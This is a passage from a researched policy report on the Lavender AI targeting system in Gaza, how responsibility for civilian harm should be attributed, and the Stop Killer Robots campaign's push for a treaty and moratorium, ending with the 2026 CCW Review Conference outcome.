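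The two explanations are compatible, because their effects multiply. If an army may risk 20 civilians per strike and knows of 50 targets, it can endanger at most 1,000 civilians. With 1,000 targets, the same rule allows it to endanger 20,000. A stricter rule would reduce the harm from a long target list. In Gaza, the policy is more likely to be the main cause, because commanders chose to pursue every junior militant and then used software to make that practical.

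### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful records would show how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected. Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* notes that nobody outside the military knows how often analysts reject a recommendation. If one name in ten was wrong, careful officers should have rejected about a tenth of the list. If they rejected only one in a hundred, at least nine in ten of the wrong names were approved. If nearly all the rejected names belonged to women, the records would confirm B.'s account almost exactly.

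Comparing units would help separate the effect of careless review from that of the casualty limits. Some units accepted a Lavender listing as enough evidence, while others demanded more, apparently under the same limits. If the stricter units killed far fewer civilians per strike, careless review caused much of the harm, but if they killed about as many, the limits are the more likely cause.

A comparison of strikes before and after the limits tightened in November 2023 would be harder to interpret because the army also began to conserve munitions that month. It used an average of nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November, but fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024.

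The military told the Times in December 2024 that a panel appointed by its chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. The panel's files could contain some of this evidence. The IDF's October 2026 article gives no review times, rejection rates or error rates. For many strikes on junior targets, military records may not show how many civilians were killed, because the army reportedly never tried to count them.

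## What could a treaty do about systems that it would not cover?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would put no limits on Lavender, as Stop Killer Robots has said. It could only stop an army from letting a weapon attack the people on a list like Lavender's without anyone approving each strike. The campaign has nevertheless cited the Lavender reports in its case for the treaty since April 2024. It explained the connection more fully in 2025, and by June 2026 it was also calling for a moratorium on AI-based targeting, which would directly cover software like Lavender.

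### The treaty the campaign wants

The campaign's treaty would ban some autonomous weapons, including all those that target people. It would impose duties on the design, development and use of the rest, such as a system that fires only at incoming missiles.

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Stop Killer Robots proposed banning weapons that target people, even if a person had meaningful control over them, because it considers such weapons an affront to human dignity. The ban would protect soldiers as well as civilians. States have been slow to take up this part of the proposal, and the draft text they were discussing in 2026 did not include it.

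If the treaty did not ban a weapon, its user would have to be able to anticipate the effects of an attack and to understand and explain them afterwards. The Israeli army's reported practice would not have met this requirement, since officers said the army stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior targets. But the requirement would apply only to people who use autonomous weapons, so it would not have covered the officers who worked with Lavender.

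The deadline for the treaty came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), rather than from the campaign. On 5 October 2023, two days before the Hamas-led attack on Israel, they jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026. Delegates were still citing the call two years later and took it to mean the end of 2026, according to *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, a note from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

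That December the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, which asked Guterres for a report on autonomous weapons. In its 2024 submission for that report, the campaign backed the 2026 date. Its closing passage cited the Gaza reports, alongside the weapons programmes of Russia and the United States, as evidence that states should hurry.

### The campaign's answer to the puzzle

Stop Killer Robots addressed the gap in 2025, when the UN asked for views on military AI in general. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* gave two reasons for treating decision-support systems and autonomous weapons as parts of one problem.

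An army could make a decision-support system part of an autonomous weapon, such as a drone loaded with Lavender's list, and the treaty would then apply to the combination. This is a good argument for a treaty, because software like Lavender already does much of what such a weapon would need to do.

The other reason is moral. The campaign argued that strikes based on "nominal human approval" of a machine's targets "do not sit far from" strikes by an autonomous weapon. The argument is persuasive if officers approved names as quickly as some of them said.

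However, this second argument also exposes a weakness in the treaty. If a token approval is almost as bad as none, a treaty that covers only weapons that attack without case-by-case human approval will not cover some very similar conduct. It could also give an army a reason to retain a token approver, so that its weapon stays outside the ban. The treaty would therefore need a companion rule on how people approve targets. This weakness is no reason to reject the treaty, because without it an army could remove the approver altogether.

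The campaign largely accepted this. It wrote that a treaty "alone may not be enough", and asked states to consider other legal instruments to preserve meaningful human control. It also said that many principles developed for autonomous weapons would have to be extended to other tools, "with adaptations", but did not specify the adaptations.

A duty to understand how a system works could apply to an intelligence officer much as it would to a weapon's operator. But a duty to limit a weapon to a certain area and period has no obvious equivalent for a list of names. States might instead require a name to expire unless an officer renewed it, or limit how many names an officer could approve in a shift. Outsiders would struggle to verify such rules because they concern an army's office routines.

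### Did the diplomacy pass over Gaza?

In April 2024, a few weeks after Abraham's report, Austria hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads". Ousman Noor, a former member of the campaign's staff, objected at the time that the diplomacy was overlooking Gaza. His objection is relevant to the strategy of using Lavender to argue for a treaty, because diplomats could spend years on weapons that might kill without human approval while an army was already using software to choose whom to bomb.

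In August, Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons that it was "horrified" by reports of decision-support systems in Gaza. It named Israel and said that minimal human approval had directly contributed to devastating harm. It also challenged governments promoting "responsible use" of military AI to say whether this practice was responsible. Stop Killer Robots (2024) raised Gaza again in October, at the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

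The objection is stronger against the governments. They sent software like Lavender to a separate set of talks, under separate resolutions:

| Resolution | Adopted | Subject | What the Assembly asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 79/62 | December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Informal consultations, which took place in May 2025 |
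| 79/239 | December 2024 | Military AI | A report by the Secretary-General, focused on areas other than autonomous weapons |
| 80/57 | December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Completion of the draft elements under discussion at the CCW |
| 80/58 | December 2025 | Military AI | Informal exchanges, which took place in June 2026 |

Neither set of talks had produced a rule that would restrain Lavender by the end of 2026. The draft text from the talks on autonomous weapons did not apply to decision-support systems. Those systems were covered in the talks on military AI, which had barely begun. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reported that the June 2026 meeting was the first of its kind under UN auspices. According to UNODA, the Assembly had asked only that states share their perspectives and that officials write a "factual summary".

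There is a case for discussing other military uses of AI separately from autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against regulating AI as a single weapon, because it usually works as part of a network of data, software and equipment. Different uses need different rules, and adding all of them to the talks on autonomous weapons could have delayed a text that was nearly ready. But keeping them out meant that those talks did not cover the software that had caused the alarm.

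### From a treaty to a moratorium

Stop Killer Robots began to widen its demands before the war in Iran. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, wrote in the *Annual Report 2025* that the campaign had expanded its mandate to include AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems. She described a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without consent and ends with algorithms that can target individuals. A treaty on autonomous weapons remained the campaign's main objective.

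At an intergovernmental summit on responsible military AI in Spain in early February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for laws rather than guidelines. Its head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, said that military AI tools must face "the same legal scrutiny" as autonomous weapons. This went further than the campaign's April 2024 statement, in which it criticised Lavender but asked only for rules on autonomy in weapons.

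The American and Israeli attack on Iran began at the end of that month and gave the demand new urgency. According to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch, American forces used Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's language model Claude to help identify priority targets and choose munitions. The American commander, Admiral Cooper, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot, as quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). If humans did make those decisions, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered these systems either.

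In mid-June the campaign joined more than 130 other organisations in the statement that names "Where's Daddy?" as well as Lavender. According to Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, the United States and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of their attack on Iran. That is about 42 an hour, compared with the 36 an hour that the Israeli air force announced at the start of the Gaza war. The comparison is rough because two countries attacked Iran, and planners may have prepared many of the targets well in advance.

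The signatories called on states to halt the use of AI tools in military targeting and to disclose how they use AI in hostilities. They also asked companies to stop selling or servicing decision-support systems for human targeting. This gave the campaign a way to act without a treaty, since a company can refuse a contract whatever its government thinks. This leverage may be limited once a contract is in force, as the signatories acknowledged, citing reports that Google and Amazon had suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with Israel.

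The joint statement was also more pessimistic about human control than the campaign's treaty proposal, which would allow some autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. The signatories said that the AI technologies used in targeting could not be meaningfully controlled in their current form, and rejected the idea that a "human in the loop" could prevent the harm. If they are right about all such software, better review would not make Lavender acceptable. The evidence from Gaza does not show that meaningful control is always impossible, because some Israeli analysts reportedly spent hours on a recommendation and sought other intelligence to confirm it.

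The moratorium call is more specific about what would have to change. In a briefing for the June exchanges, Human Rights Watch set out the call's terms and said it was joining the campaign's call for action. States would immediately stop using any AI system, including generative AI, "as the basis for targeting decisions", and would disclose the role of AI in their use of force and its effects on civilians.

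The moratorium would last until states met several conditions. They would have to keep unreliable data, and data gathered in violation of human rights, out of systems that contribute to the use of force. Military systems would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and people would have to control them at a speed and scale within human "cognitive capacities". States would also have to ensure that life-and-death decisions were not automated in practice.

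Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, would fail most of these conditions. It drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's population, and some officers approved its results without learning the reasons for them. The condition about automation in practice also addresses the weakness in the proposed treaty, because token approval would no longer be enough.

The phrase "as the basis", however, could let the IDF claim that it already complies. The IDF says that a listing in Lavender is never sufficient grounds for attacking someone, so it could argue that its analysts base their decisions on other intelligence and use Lavender only to organise it. The joint statement leaves less room for this argument because it asks states to halt the use of AI tools in targeting altogether. But that wording might also rule out uses that protect civilians, such as software that warns a commander about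 a nearby hospital. A workable rule would probably have to specify what an analyst must establish independently of the software.

Part of the demand has a basis in existing law. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that uses AI to speed up its attacks cannot use the resulting time pressure to excuse weaker checks. The argument is strong for the junior militants in Gaza, whom the army reportedly chose to bomb at home. It is weaker for a target who is about to attack, because the urgency does not come from the software.

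### What became of the 2026 deadline

Declared support for a treaty on autonomous weapons grew after the Lavender reports. The campaign counted 130 states in favour by August 2026, up from more than 115 in 2024. In December 2025, 164 countries voted for resolution 80/57 in the full General Assembly, according to the annual report. On 29 October 2026, the First Committee adopted that year's resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 states in favour, Stop Killer Robots reported. The two votes took place at different stages, so their totals are not directly comparable.

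States that voted for these resolutions were not voting to start negotiations. In August 2024 the campaign urged states to pass a resolution that year mandating treaty talks in the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. States instead adopted resolution 79/62, which led to two days of informal consultations in New York. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly encouraged the CCW to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations". The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

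Guterres and the ICRC renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they described as machines autonomously targeting people. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not call for a blanket ban, and that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed that anyone had used such weapons on the battlefield. Stop Killer Robots, however, wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from the same month, that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine.

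The decisive meeting was the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended in the early hours of 21 November. The campaign wanted it to launch negotiations on a binding protocol, with one year to complete them. A clear majority initially backed a similar proposal with a deadline of 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority then gave up one phrase after another. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained a commitment to "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

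States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Reuters (2026) reported that they pledged to develop new rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called it "disappointing" but said it "could have been much worse".

Løvold, who favours binding rules, considers the outcome a failure. It was a small advance, because states have now agreed to work on the instrument itself, whereas the expert group's previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). But the instrument's legal status is as uncertain as before, and states can no longer meet the goal of concluding a treaty by the end of 2026.

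The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the demand for binding rules. They have argued for years that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. The United States has preferred non-binding guidance, while Russia has said that there is no convincing case for new restrictions. Israel and the United States have also argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so help armies obey the law. The dispute over existing law recurred in the drafting in Geneva, where one version would have had the new protocol mainly "clarify" or "codify" current rules. Russia's delegation also reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

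Both the campaign and these governments can use Lavender to support their case. If officers approved names in seconds and treated doubtful cases as militants, they probably broke existing rules, so an opponent of the treaty could say that the world needs better compliance rather than more law. The campaign replies that existing rules are too general and that specific duties would make legal limits clearer. This is plausible, because it is easier to establish whether anyone could explain an attack afterwards than whether a commander took "feasible" precautions. But a specific duty helps only if it applies to the system in question, and the draft in Geneva did not apply to Lavender.

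Van Rooijen's response to the outcome obscured this point. She said that "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle" was already on the battlefield, and that delaying a treaty put civilians at risk. But the delayed treaty would not have restrained software like Lavender, which is a form of AI in the targeting cycle.

States that want a treaty can still pursue one without Russia's consent. Stop Killer Robots explained before the conference that, under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and a negotiating conference must follow if at least 65 member states agree. By August, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate from the existing draft. That would be just enough, although some may be unwilling to go ahead without the major military powers. A treaty negotiated this way would bind only the states that joined it, but the campaign hopes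 to build a stigma that could also influence the others. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might eventually make armies more reluctant to automate other steps in choosing whom to kill.
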